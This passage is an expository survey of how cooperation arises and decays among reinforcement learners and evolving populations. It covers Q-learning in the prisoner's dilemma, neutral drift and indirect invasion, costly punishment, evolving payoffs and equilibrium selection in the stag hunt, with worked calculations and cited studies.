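where Q_D and Q_C are the values of defecting and cooperating, and T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a learner that values both actions equally cooperates half the time. If defection looks better by 1 point it cooperates 27% of the time, and if defection looks better by 5 points, 0.7% of the time. High temperatures make the choice close to a coin toss, and low ones make the learner take the better-looking action almost every time.

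### The resting point

Take two Q-learners without memory in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Their estimates stop moving, on average, when each matches what the action actually brings. Both estimates include the same future term, γ · max Q, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. What remains is the gain from defecting in a single round, which is 1 + p when the partner cooperates with probability p. At a temperature of 1, two learners who behave alike are therefore at rest when

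p = 1 / (1 + exp(1 + p)).

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so there is only one solution. Substituting 0.2 into the right side gives 0.231, substituting 0.231 gives 0.226, and repeating the substitution leads to about 0.227. Each learner then earns about 1.63 points a round, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

Game theorists call this a logit quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses better replies more often than worse ones, rather than always choosing a best reply as in a Nash equilibrium, but still correctly anticipates how often the other will choose each action. It is a model of bounded rationality, and experiments suggest that people's choices sometimes come close to it. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduces cooperation in this game to 3%, while raising it to 10 gives 46%. As the temperature approaches zero, the solution approaches the Nash equilibrium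 of mutual defection.

Several earlier mathematical models of Q-learning predicted that the learners would reach this point within a few hundred rounds, wherever they started and whatever their discount factor.

### Two million rounds of cooperation

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, compared these predictions with the program. They used the payoffs above, a temperature of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8. In one run, the two learners started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Within a few hundred rounds both were cooperating almost all the time, and they continued for about two million rounds before cooperation collapsed.

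This happens because Q-learning updates only the value of the action taken. While both learners cooperate, the value of cooperating climbs towards 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15. Defecting once against a cooperator and then returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15, or 17. But the first learner started with a value of −1.1 for defection and the second with −0.4, and they could correct these estimates only by defecting.

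Suppose a learner's value for cooperating has reached 15 while its value for defecting is still 2. With a gap of 13 points, the logit rule makes it defect about once in 440,000 rounds. Each defection raises the outdated value for defecting by 1% of the remaining error, or 0.15, which makes the next defection about 16% more likely. The waits between defections get shorter and add up to roughly three million rounds, the same order of magnitude as in the run that Goll and colleagues describe.

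This is drift in the full sense because the learners start near a cooperative outcome, respond only to their own payoffs, and move predictably towards defection. As long as the partner cooperates, a learner's low estimate of the value of defection can only rise. The time at which cooperation ends varies a great deal from run to run.

Goll and colleagues then built a model in which the learner's estimate of each action's value changes at a speed proportional to how often the learner takes that action. This model reproduced both the long cooperation and its end. The earlier models had in effect updated every estimate at every step, so none could become outdated.

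Starting values matter for the same reason. The long cooperative phases appeared when the Q-values started around 0, but not when they started around 25, which is more than any action in this game can yield. When the values start too high, each action yields less than its Q-value predicts, so that value falls and the learner switches to the other action. It therefore soon gains experience of both.

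After cooperation ended, the learners kept switching between two roles indefinitely instead of settling at 0.227. For a long time, one learner almost always defected while the other cooperated about 27% of the time. The first learner's estimated value of cooperating was now the outdated one, and it slowly caught up. As that learner began to cooperate more, its partner's payoffs rose. The partner was mostly defecting, so its estimated value of defecting rose fastest and it almost stopped cooperating, which reversed the roles.

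In the model, at a temperature of 1, this oscillation begins when the discount factor passes about 0.75. Below that, all pairs eventually reach the resting point of 0.227. Above it, two identical learners can still get there, but the slightest difference between them leads to oscillation. The discount factor affects only whether the learners can stay at the resting point, not where it is. Goll's thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (2026), reports the same temporary cooperation and oscillation in learners that remember the previous round.

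### Judging stability from a finite test

Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts for a very long time without being a true resting point. The cooperative phase in Goll and colleagues' run lasted about two million rounds, so a test covering 100,000 of them would have shown almost perfect cooperation throughout. With a discount factor of 0.97, one of their model's cooperative phases lasted longer than any simulation they could feasibly run, although the equations show that it must end.

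A longer test helps only partly, because each defection makes the next more likely, so the defection rate during the test is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. If n independent trials show no fault, the fault rate is probably below 3/n, but only if that rate is constant, which it isn't here.

Goll and colleagues recommend tracking all the changing quantities, including the Q-values, and not just behaviour. In the example above, the value of defecting would be rising slowly from 2 while the cooperation rate still looked perfect.

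A tester who can control the learner could also make it defect. Each forced defection against a cooperating partner moves the learner's estimate for defecting 1% of the remaining distance to 17, so after about 200 of them the estimate would rise from 2 to 15 and match the value of cooperating. The partner would earn nothing in those rounds, and its value for cooperating would drop from 15 to about 10. If its value for defecting were also near 2, it would still cooperate almost every time. The test would therefore take about 200 rounds to reveal a breakdown in cooperation that might otherwise take millions of rounds to appear.

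Another check is to start the same learners in very different states and see whether they end up behaving alike. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) did this with ten starting points for each setting. Under some settings, the runs still disagreed after 200 million rounds. Under others, they seemed close to agreement but were switching between long spells of different behaviour, so an average over the run could mislead.

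### Aspirations and lucky streaks

Chance plays a larger part in a model that the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied in 2002. Their learners, much like Simon's satisficers, compare each payoff with an aspiration level and repeat actions whose payoffs meet it. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts replicated the model in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008). In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The aspiration level is fixed at 2.

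The learner first converts its payoff into a stimulus between −1 and 1 by subtracting its aspiration level and dividing by the largest possible difference between a payoff and that level. With an aspiration level of 2, the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, ½, −½ and −1. The learner then adjusts the probability of the action it just took by a fraction equal to the size of the stimulus times the learning rate. A positive stimulus closes that fraction of the gap between the probability and 1, while a negative stimulus reduces the probability by that fraction of its current value.

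If both players cooperate with probability p, averaging over the four possible outcomes gives an expected change in p proportional to

(1 − p)(1 − 2p − 2p²).

This expression is zero at p = 0.37, positive below that, and negative between 0.37 and 1. On average, then, two learners who start at 0.9 move down to 0.37. But the expression is also zero at p = 1, where both players always cooperate and are satisfied, so neither has any reason to change. A lucky streak can take them there. At a learning rate of 0.5, five mutual cooperations in a row raise p from 0.37 to 0.85. The chance of such a streak is about 1 in 190, but it is likely to come up over a long game. Flache and Macy (2002) called this route "stochastic collusion".

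The learning rate determines whether learners' behaviour depends more on luck or on the average tendency. At a rate of 0.5, two learners who each start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating have about a 44% chance of never defecting again. At a rate of 1/16, each success changes their behaviour less, so the chance falls to about 1 in 700, and nearly all pairs first drift down towards a probability of 0.37.

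Macy and Flache reported settings in which every run "locked" into mutual cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues pointed out that every outcome in those experiments was still possible after any finite number of rounds. They also found that rare mistakes change the model's behaviour dramatically. Suppose both players are certain to cooperate (p = 1), the learning rate is 0.5, and one player defects by accident. If both learn from the result, the defector is encouraged to defect as strongly as possible, and the other player is discouraged from cooperating as strongly as possible. Each then has an even chance of defecting in the next round.

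If the aspiration level were above 3, mutual cooperation would disappoint both players and they could not lock into it. If it were below 1, mutual defection would satisfy them too, and they could lock into that instead.

### Outdated estimates that restore cooperation

Outdated estimates can also restore cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, by Banchio and Mantegazza, studies Q-learners without memory that use a different choice rule, ε-greedy. Such a learner takes the action with the higher estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. It therefore keeps trying defection at a steady rate, however low its estimate of defection's value.

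While both learners cooperate, experiments with defection earn high payoffs, so the estimated value of defecting rises. Eventually one learner switches to defection, and the other soon follows. Joint defection yields low payoffs, so the estimated value of defecting falls. The learners now rarely try cooperation, so its estimated value stays close to what it was when both cooperated. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both return to it. The learners experiment independently, but each one's payoff depends on both players' actions, so their estimation errors are correlated and they tend to switch at nearly the same time. The cycles vary randomly in length, and the learners cooperate most of the time.

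Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the cycles disappear if the learner updates the values of all its actions at the same speed. Goll and colleagues also traced their long cooperative phase to unequal updating, so two quite different analyses support the conclusion that it makes the cooperation possible. Unequal updating delays the collapse under the logit rule and helps learners recover from it under ε-greedy choice.

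Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out how much exploration this kind of cooperation can survive. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Learners without memory that start with optimistic enough estimates come to cooperate more often than they defect, provided that

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

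If the benefit is twice the cost, cooperation disappears once the learners choose at random more than about 29% of the time. If the benefit is only a quarter more than the cost, the limit is about 11%. Geng and colleagues call this cooperation a "pseudo-equilibrium", because defection is still the better action and the learners cooperate only because they explore too little to find that out.

Such cases matter to economists because firms increasingly let programs set their prices. For competing sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high, which is called tacit collusion when there is no explicit agreement. Customers pay the higher price whether or not the cooperation is an equilibrium, but the difference matters to the sellers because a rival could exploit a pair of programs in a pseudo-equilibrium by simply undercutting them.

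### Memory, payoffs and exploration

Learners that remember the previous round can do better because they can make their cooperation conditional on what happened in it. Win-stay, lose-shift is the strategy that most often sustains their cooperation. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. When both players use it and one defects by accident, both defect once and then cooperate again. Learners don't settle on tit-for-tat, because exploration keeps producing accidental defections, and a patient learner does better to forgive them.

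With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, even win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium. A player who defects against it gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3), so any discounting makes defection worthwhile. If mutual cooperation gave 4 points, the gain would be 1 and the later loss 3, so win-stay, lose-shift would be an equilibrium for discount factors above 1/3.

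Cooperation can end even when it is an equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that learners that never stop exploring keep returning to many different strategies, including always-defect, if their learning rate is low enough. Neither cooperation nor defection is permanent, so the researchers asked which the learners spend more time on. A learner abandons a strategy when errors in its estimates reverse its ranking of two actions, so a strategy should last longer if the values of the two actions are further apart.

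When mutual cooperation pays 4, the discount factor is δ and learners almost never explore, the smallest gap in value between cooperating and defecting under win-stay, lose-shift is 3δ − 1, the later loss from defecting minus the immediate gain. Under always-defect the gap is 1, because defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The two gaps are equal at δ = 2/3, and above that learners should spend more time cooperating than defecting. The table applies Meylahn and Schäfer's formula to other rewards for mutual cooperation, keeping the other payoffs at 5, 1 and 0.

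| Reward for mutual cooperation | Discount factor above which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | Above which cooperation should dominate, with almost no exploration | The same, with 10% random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | never | never | never |
| 3.5 | 0.60 | never | never |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The formula is a rule of thumb because it does not account for differences in how much the estimates fluctuate. Meylahn and Schäfer tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. Its predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

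A lower payoff for being exploited widens the gap under always-defect and so makes defection last longer. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that this payoff helps predict whether Q-learners cooperate. The learners' cooperation rates correlated with those of people in similar laboratory games, with a coefficient above 0.8.

Random fluctuations can help cooperation when the payoffs favour it. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, compared learning with and without these fluctuations. Without fluctuations, learners reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40–50% of starting points, and only when the learning and exploration rates were low. With fluctuations, the figure rose above 80%. The researchers suspect that fluctuations move learners out of always-defect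 more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift, which fits the comparison of gaps.

More exploration during training can lower or raise cooperation, depending on the game. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learners with one round of memory on twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people in the laboratory. With the standard amount of exploration, the programs cooperated less than people in all twelve versions, significantly so in eight. The programs never cooperated more than 60% of the time, while people reached 90% in some versions. In one version with a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs 0.35%. When the programs explored far more during training, they cooperated even less in most versions, but slightly more than people did where both the discount factor and the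 reward for cooperation were high.

The table's formula fits some of these results. In the versions with the highest reward, it puts the threshold at a discount factor of about 0.65, and the programs cooperated very little at 0.5 but substantially at 0.75. With the middle reward, it predicts that defection will always dominate, yet at a discount factor of 0.95 the programs that explored the most cooperated more than people did, possibly because these programs explored less as training went on, whereas the formula assumes a constant rate of exploration.

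Kasberger and colleagues stopped training once neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, then froze the estimates and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. This shows which strategies the programs learn, but not whether they would keep cooperating if they continued learning and exploring. The strategies also depended on whom the programs trained with. Programs with a permanent partner often learned win-stay, lose-shift, and some learned to cooperate only after both had defected, which produces cooperation in every other round. When the programs changed partners within larger groups, the alternating strategy disappeared, and many learned grim trigger instead, which cooperates only as long as both players have done so.

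## How harmless changes in a population open the way to defectors

A population can shift towards strategies that earn more even if each member plays one strategy for life and learns nothing. If successful strategies leave more copies, through reproduction or imitation, they become more common. This selection optimises without foresight, because a strategy spreads according to what it earns in the current mix of strategies, even if its spread later lets others in.

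The Wright–Fisher process is a standard way to simulate this. A fixed number of players meet in random pairs and collect payoffs. The program then picks a parent for each player in the next generation, with a probability proportional to the parent's payoff. Occasionally a new player is a mutant, which plays a different strategy from its parent. If a mutant earns 2 where everyone else earns 3, it leaves two-thirds of a successor on average, so its line soon dies out. A mutant that also earns 3 leaves one successor on average, and the number of its descendants rises and falls at random. This random change among equally successful strategies is called neutral drift.

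### From tit-for-tat to always-defect

In this example, the prisoner's dilemma has payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the game has a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, so it lasts four rounds on average. The table gives the average payoff per round to the strategy named in each row, weighting each round by the chance of reaching it.

| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
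|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Always-defect | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The opening round carries a quarter of the weight, so a defector who meets tit-for-tat gets ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2.

Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat. A lone defector earns 2 while the others earn 3, and selection eliminates it. A lone unconditional cooperator earns 3, as much as the others. As long as nobody defects, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players behave identically, so the share of unconditional cooperators changes only by neutral drift.

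If a fraction q of the population always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, a rare defector earns 2(1 − q) + 5q, or 2 + 3q. This exceeds the 3 that the other players earn when q is above one third. Defectors therefore can't spread among tit-for-tat players alone, but they can once harmless unconditional cooperators have become common enough. Game theorists call this an indirect invasion.

In a population of 1,000, the descendants of a single neutral mutant have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of ever making up a third of the total. A larger population lowers each mutant's chance but produces proportionally more mutants, so size alone does not prevent neutral mutations from spreading this far, although the spread takes more generations.

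Defectors can spread once unconditional cooperators exceed one third of the population, but they may not take over. They exploit an unconditional cooperator in every round and a tit-for-tat player only once, so as they multiply they reduce the share of unconditional cooperators, on whom their advantage depends. In the replicator equation, the usual model of a very large population, each strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With these payoffs, the model predicts that a few defectors take over the whole population only if more than two thirds of it cooperates unconditionally. If the share is one half, defectors rise to about 26% of the population and then die out, leaving unconditional cooperators at about 14%. A failed invasion like this makes the population harder to invade the next time. Defectors are therefore most likely to take over when unconditional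 cooperation spreads for a long time before any of them appear.

### Degrees of stability

Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium here, and the population leaves it anyway. Evolutionary theorists have proposed stricter tests of stability. The best known is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Write u(s, t) for the payoff to strategy s against strategy t. As Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, sets out the definition, s is evolutionarily stable if for every other strategy t one of two things is true:

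- u(s, s) > u(t, s), so the mutant does worse against the common strategy; or
- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t), so the mutant does equally well against the common strategy but worse against copies of itself.

Neutral stability relaxes the final inequality to "at least as great", so it rules out mutants with an advantage but allows those that do equally well. Robustness against indirect invasions lies between evolutionary stability and neutral stability. It allows neutral mutants provided that no chain of them leads to a mutant with an advantage.

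| Test, from weakest to strictest | Does tit-for-tat pass at a continuation probability of 3/4? |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Yes |
| Neutrally stable | Yes |
| Robust against indirect invasions | No, because always-cooperate can let in always-defect |
| Evolutionarily stable | No, because always-cooperate does equally well |

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein showed in 1984 that no pure strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that infinitely many are neutrally stable. García and van Veelen then proved, in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), that when the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

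A construction in Volij's paper shows why cooperative equilibria have this weakness. Any strategy that sustains cooperation must respond to defection in a way that makes it unprofitable. In equilibrium nobody defects, so nobody sees the response. A copy of the strategy that treats every defection as cooperation therefore behaves identically to the original when either one plays against itself or the other. Selection favours neither, but always-defect can exploit the copy freely.

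Giving strategies more memory or a cleverer way to punish defectors does not remove the problem, because a mutant can lack that punishment too. García and van Veelen conclude that how a population explores new strategies matters more for cooperation than how sophisticated the strategies are.

The argument assumes that players always make the moves they intend. If they sometimes defect by accident, other players punish them, and a mutant that never punishes may no longer be neutral. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) studied populations of 100 players who made the wrong move 1% of the time. When players gave up little enough of their own payoff by cooperating, no mutant was more likely than a neutral one to replace win-stay, lose-shift. A win-stay, lose-shift player who accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator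 keeps defecting, because the strategy defects whenever the two players' last moves differed. It therefore earns more than the cooperator, which prevents unconditional cooperation from spreading as a neutral mutation. But the mutants in that test came from only 16 deterministic strategies. When Baek and colleagues let players cooperate with any probability, strategies very similar to win-stay, lose-shift could enter the population, and some of those were easier for defectors to invade.

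### Cycles in simulated populations

García and van Veelen simulated populations of up to about 1,000 players to test whether they often take the way out that has been proved to exist. The continuation probability was 0.75, and there was one mutation per 10,000 births. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. Lowering the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 4 raises the threshold from one third to five ninths.

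Each player was a finite automaton with no fixed limit on its number of states. A mutation could add a state, delete one, change the move made in a state, or change which state came next. A finite number of mutations could therefore turn any strategy that such a machine can play into any other. The populations began with everyone defecting.

The average payoff rose and fell repeatedly between the levels for defection and cooperation. To find out why, García and van Veelen first checked whether the common strategies were Nash equilibria. For each one, a program calculated the highest payoff that any opponent could earn against it and compared this with what the strategy earned against itself. Large populations spent almost all their time at equilibria. The researchers then classified every departure from an equilibrium. They counted it as an indirect invasion if a series of neutral mutants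 was followed by one with an advantage, but not if it went through a mutant at a disadvantage. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of departures in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

Neutral drift can also lead a population back to cooperation. Among defectors, a strategy called suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the other player, does as well as always-defect because no one cooperates and so it keeps defecting. Its share of the population can therefore grow by drift. Suppose a mutant then appears that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies from then on. With the payoffs in the first table, this mutant earns 2.25 against suspicious tit-for-tat and about 0.56 against always-defect, while everyone else earns 1. It therefore spreads if suspicious tit-for-tat makes up more than about 26% of the population. If always-defect disappears,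 the two remaining strategies settle into a mixture that earns about 2.8 per player, until another mutant disrupts it.

The theory predicts that a population will leave any given cooperative equilibrium, but not that it will stay in defection. The neutral step alone would not count as drift away from cooperation, because it does not respond to payoffs and changes nobody's behaviour. Cooperation is lost afterwards, when defectors spread in response to payoffs. The long-run harm depends on how quickly the population leaves cooperation compared with how quickly it returns.

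### When punishment has a cost

Watching the other player and staying ready to retaliate may take more effort than doing neither. A company that has audited an honest supplier for years without finding anything can save money by ending the audits. In the population model, if this effort lowers tit-for-tat's payoff even slightly, always-cooperate has a steady advantage over it, so unconditional cooperation can spread without relying on luck.

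*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) uses the replicator equation to model a population playing endless games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When tit-for-tat had no payoff penalty, the population nearly always ended as a mixture of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. With even a small penalty and no mutation, always-cooperate displaced tit-for-tat, then always-defect displaced always-cooperate, and cooperation died out.

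Not every reciprocal strategy loses its punishment in this way. Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, used the number of an automaton's states as a tie-breaker, so that a simpler machine can replace a more complex one that does no better. Tit-for-tat fails this test because two tit-for-tat players never use the state in which they defect, so always-cooperate does equally well with one state fewer. But they found that the surviving outcomes are those with the highest total payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma means cooperation in almost every round.

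One survivor is a machine called TAT-FOR-TIT. It starts by defecting and changes its move whenever the other player defects. When two of these machines play each other, both defect once and then cooperate for good, so they use both their states in every game. A mutant that drops the defecting state becomes an unconditional cooperator, and TAT-FOR-TIT then defects against it in every round. The opening defection does not measurably lower the machine's payoff in an endless game, and it exposes any player that has lost the ability to retaliate.

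Volij used the same machines and the same tie-breaker but reached the opposite conclusion, that always-defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. The two analyses differ in when they take complexity into account. In an endless game, a few tit-for-tat players among defectors lose nothing measurable against the defectors and gain when they meet each other. Binmore and Samuelson count that gain before they look at complexity, so always-defect fails their test. Volij counts tit-for-tat's extra state against it first, because the tit-for-tat players need that state in every game but rarely meet each other.

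Van Veelen and García, who proved the result about neutral mutants, used simulations in *In and out of Equilibrium II* (2012) to test which view fits better. They subtracted a fixed cost from each automaton's payoff for every state it had. Binmore and Samuelson's view fits best when the cost is low and the population small, since a slight disadvantage then makes little difference to which strategies spread. Volij's fits best when the cost is high and the population large. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, they compared costs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero per state, and cooperation increased as the cost fell. In endless games, a cost of 0.1 brought cooperation close to zero. Even with no cost, cooperation stayed below 100%.

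A small penalty for complexity slows the recovery of cooperation and speeds up its collapse. A population usually needs more complex strategies to move from defection to cooperation, but it can leave cooperation through strategies that are equally complex or simpler.

### How long cooperation lasts in each cycle

A population that cycles can still cooperate most of the time. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, simulated finite populations with three strategies: always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Under some conditions it spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat, even though always-defect was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy against which every alternative does worse.

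Long games help to explain this result. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, tit-for-tat earns more than always-defect once its share of the population exceeds (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), where δ is the continuation probability. That share is 20% when δ is 3/4 and about 0.5% when δ is 0.99, so in the longer game two tit-for-tat players in a population of 100 already do better than the defectors. An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players has no advantage, or only a slight one if playing tit-for-tat slightly reduces a player's payoff, so its chance of taking over is only about 1 in 100. The population therefore leaves defection faster than it leaves tit-for-tat, and spends most of its time at tit-for-tat.

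*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) criticises this choice of strategies because it favours cooperation. Two of the three cooperate with each other, so if payoffs have little influence and all strategies are about equally common, cooperators outnumber defectors from the outset. When García and Traulsen added the other strategies that respond to an opponent's last move, cooperation became less common, an effect they describe as modest but noticeable. Modellers would normally leave out some of these strategies, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, which could be about as common as always-defect.

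Baek and colleagues found a larger change when they allowed mistakes. They used the same three strategies plus one that does the opposite of the other player's last move. The population spent 61.9% of its time at always-defect. A single unconditional cooperator now had an advantage among tit-for-tat players, because two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other for many rounds after a mistake. A single defector also had an advantage among unconditional cooperators. But it took two tit-for-tat players to gain an advantage among defectors, so defection was the hardest state to leave.

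The result changed again when players could also take their own last move into account. The table gives the share of time the population spent at two of the 16 strategies then available.

| Cost of cooperating | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 26.0% | 10.9% |
| High | 7.8% | 26.6% |

When cooperators gave up little payoff and selection was strong, win-stay, lose-shift reached almost 100%. A longer memory therefore supported cooperation in this model, but only if cooperators did not have to give up too much.

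Extortion can help populations move away from defection. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found that extortionate strategies, which claim a larger share of the gains from cooperation than their opponents in a fixed ratio, can enter a population of defectors by neutral drift. These strategies reward opponents for cooperating, so more cooperative mutants can follow. Without extortionate strategies, average payoffs were lower at every population size, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation.

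Hilbe and colleagues' model favoured cooperation in large populations, whereas large populations favour defection when complexity reduces a strategy's payoff by a fixed amount. Selection favours whichever strategy has the advantage more reliably in a larger population. In their model that was usually a generous strategy, although unconditional cooperators could still undermine it and let defectors in.

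When Toupo and colleagues allowed mutation, always-defect did not necessarily win permanently. They tried each of the six possible one-way mutations between their three strategies, and every one could produce lasting cycles with substantial cooperation. When tit-for-tat mutated into always-cooperate, the population could end up in either such a cycle or a stable state of full defection, depending on where it started.

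Regular mutation could also protect tit-for-tat by producing defectors often enough to keep unconditional cooperators rare, as in the example where a failed incursion cut the unconditional cooperators' share from 50% to 14%. But more mutation does not always help cooperation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* that evolving populations switched between cooperative and uncooperative end states as the mutation rate, the rate at which players were replaced and the length of memory changed.

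### When payoffs evolve along with strategies

The payoffs are fixed in all these models, but players can often change them. Partners who trust each other may commit more to a joint project, which raises both the benefit and the cost of cooperating. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let payoffs evolve in this way. A cooperator pays a cost C to give its partner a benefit B, so mutual cooperation earns each player B − C and mutual defection earns nothing. They simulated populations of 100 players, who played endlessly repeated games and could respond to the previous round. B started at 3 and C at 1.

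At first only strategies could mutate, and cooperation became common. Then Stewart and Plotkin also allowed mutations that changed the benefit, B, by up to 0.1 in either direction, with the cost, C, changing so that B = 1.25C + 1.75. Over 100,000 repetitions of the simulation, the costs and benefits grew, and cooperation gave way to defection.

A cooperator paired with other cooperators gains from higher stakes, because B − C rises with C, so selection favours each increase. But each increase also lowers the ratio of benefit to cost. Stewart and Plotkin derived formulas for which strategies can resist every mutant, and the results depend on this ratio. The table applies the formulas at three points as the stakes rise. The last two columns give the share of strategies that can resist every mutant, first among those that cooperate with copies of themselves, then among those that defect against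 them.

| Cost C | Benefit B | Reward for mutual cooperation | Ratio B/C | Resistant cooperators | Resistant defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 18% | 32% |

Between the first row and the last, the reward for mutual cooperation more than doubles, but the share of cooperative strategies that can defend themselves falls by about three quarters. Average payoffs often declined because fewer pairs collected the reward as it grew. This is a clear case of drift, since each increase in the stakes benefited the cooperators who made it, but together the increases removed the conditions that had kept cooperation stable.

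The collapse also occurred when selection was weak, when new strategies differed only slightly from old ones, and when payoffs mutated less often than strategies. But it depended on how costs and benefits were linked. If benefits could rise while costs stayed the same, cooperation remained stable. If costs rose faster than benefits, cooperation became more common, because cooperators then gained by lowering both, which improved the ratio of benefits to costs.

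In another version, mutations could also let an exploited cooperator recover part of the benefit lost to a defector. Cooperation collapsed as before, but the few remaining cooperators gained by recovering more, until cooperating with a defector became better than defecting against one. The game was then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and most populations came to alternate between cooperation and defection.

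Stewart and Plotkin cite marine bacteria of the family Vibrionaceae as a natural example of linked costs and benefits. These bacteria release iron-collecting molecules that their neighbours can also use. A mutation that improves a cell's uptake of these molecules brings it more iron but takes more energy. Defectors are often common in such populations, as the model predicts, but their frequency alone does not show that rising stakes are the cause.

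## How rare mistakes move a group from the better equilibrium to the safer one

In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a player surrounded by cooperators does best by cooperating. Groups can still abandon cooperation, because players sometimes make mistakes and the others then switch to the safer choice.

*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) traces the game to an example Jean-Jacques Rousseau used in 1755 to discuss the origins of the social contract. A hunter can join a stag hunt, which fails unless everyone takes part, or catch hares alone. The table gives the payoffs for two players, with the row player's first.

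| | Other player hunts stag | Other player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row player hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row player hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together is a cooperative equilibrium even if the players meet only once, because a player who switched to hare would earn 3 instead of 4. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to stag alone would earn nothing. A player who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so stag has the higher expected payoff only if p is above three quarters.

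In John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's terms, the stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, meaning that every player earns more in it than in the hare equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant, which in a game like this means that hare is the best reply to a player who is equally likely to choose stag or hare. Against such a player, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2 on average. In their 1988 theory, they held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance.

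### Counting the mistakes

Two papers model which equilibrium a group reaches when its members reason very little and do not forecast what the others will do next. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993), whichever action is currently more successful spreads, and in every period some players may choose the other action by mistake. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players see only part of what others did in the past, choose the best reply to that, and occasionally make mistakes.

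Suppose twenty people each play the stag hunt with all nineteen others in every round. Occasionally a player reconsiders and picks the best reply to what the others are doing. If everyone is hunting stag and four players switch to hare by mistake, each remaining stag hunter still meets fifteen other stag hunters and averages 60/19, or 3.16. That beats hare, so the group recovers. After five mistakes, each stag hunter meets only fourteen others, averages 2.95 and would do better with hare. If one of them reconsiders and switches, the rest have even more reason to follow, and soon the whole group is hunting hare.

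It takes at least five mistakes to end stag hunting, and five aren't always enough. Each of the five mistaken players still meets fifteen stag hunters, so if one of them reconsiders first, that player returns to stag and the group recovers. Six mistakes are enough whoever reconsiders first.

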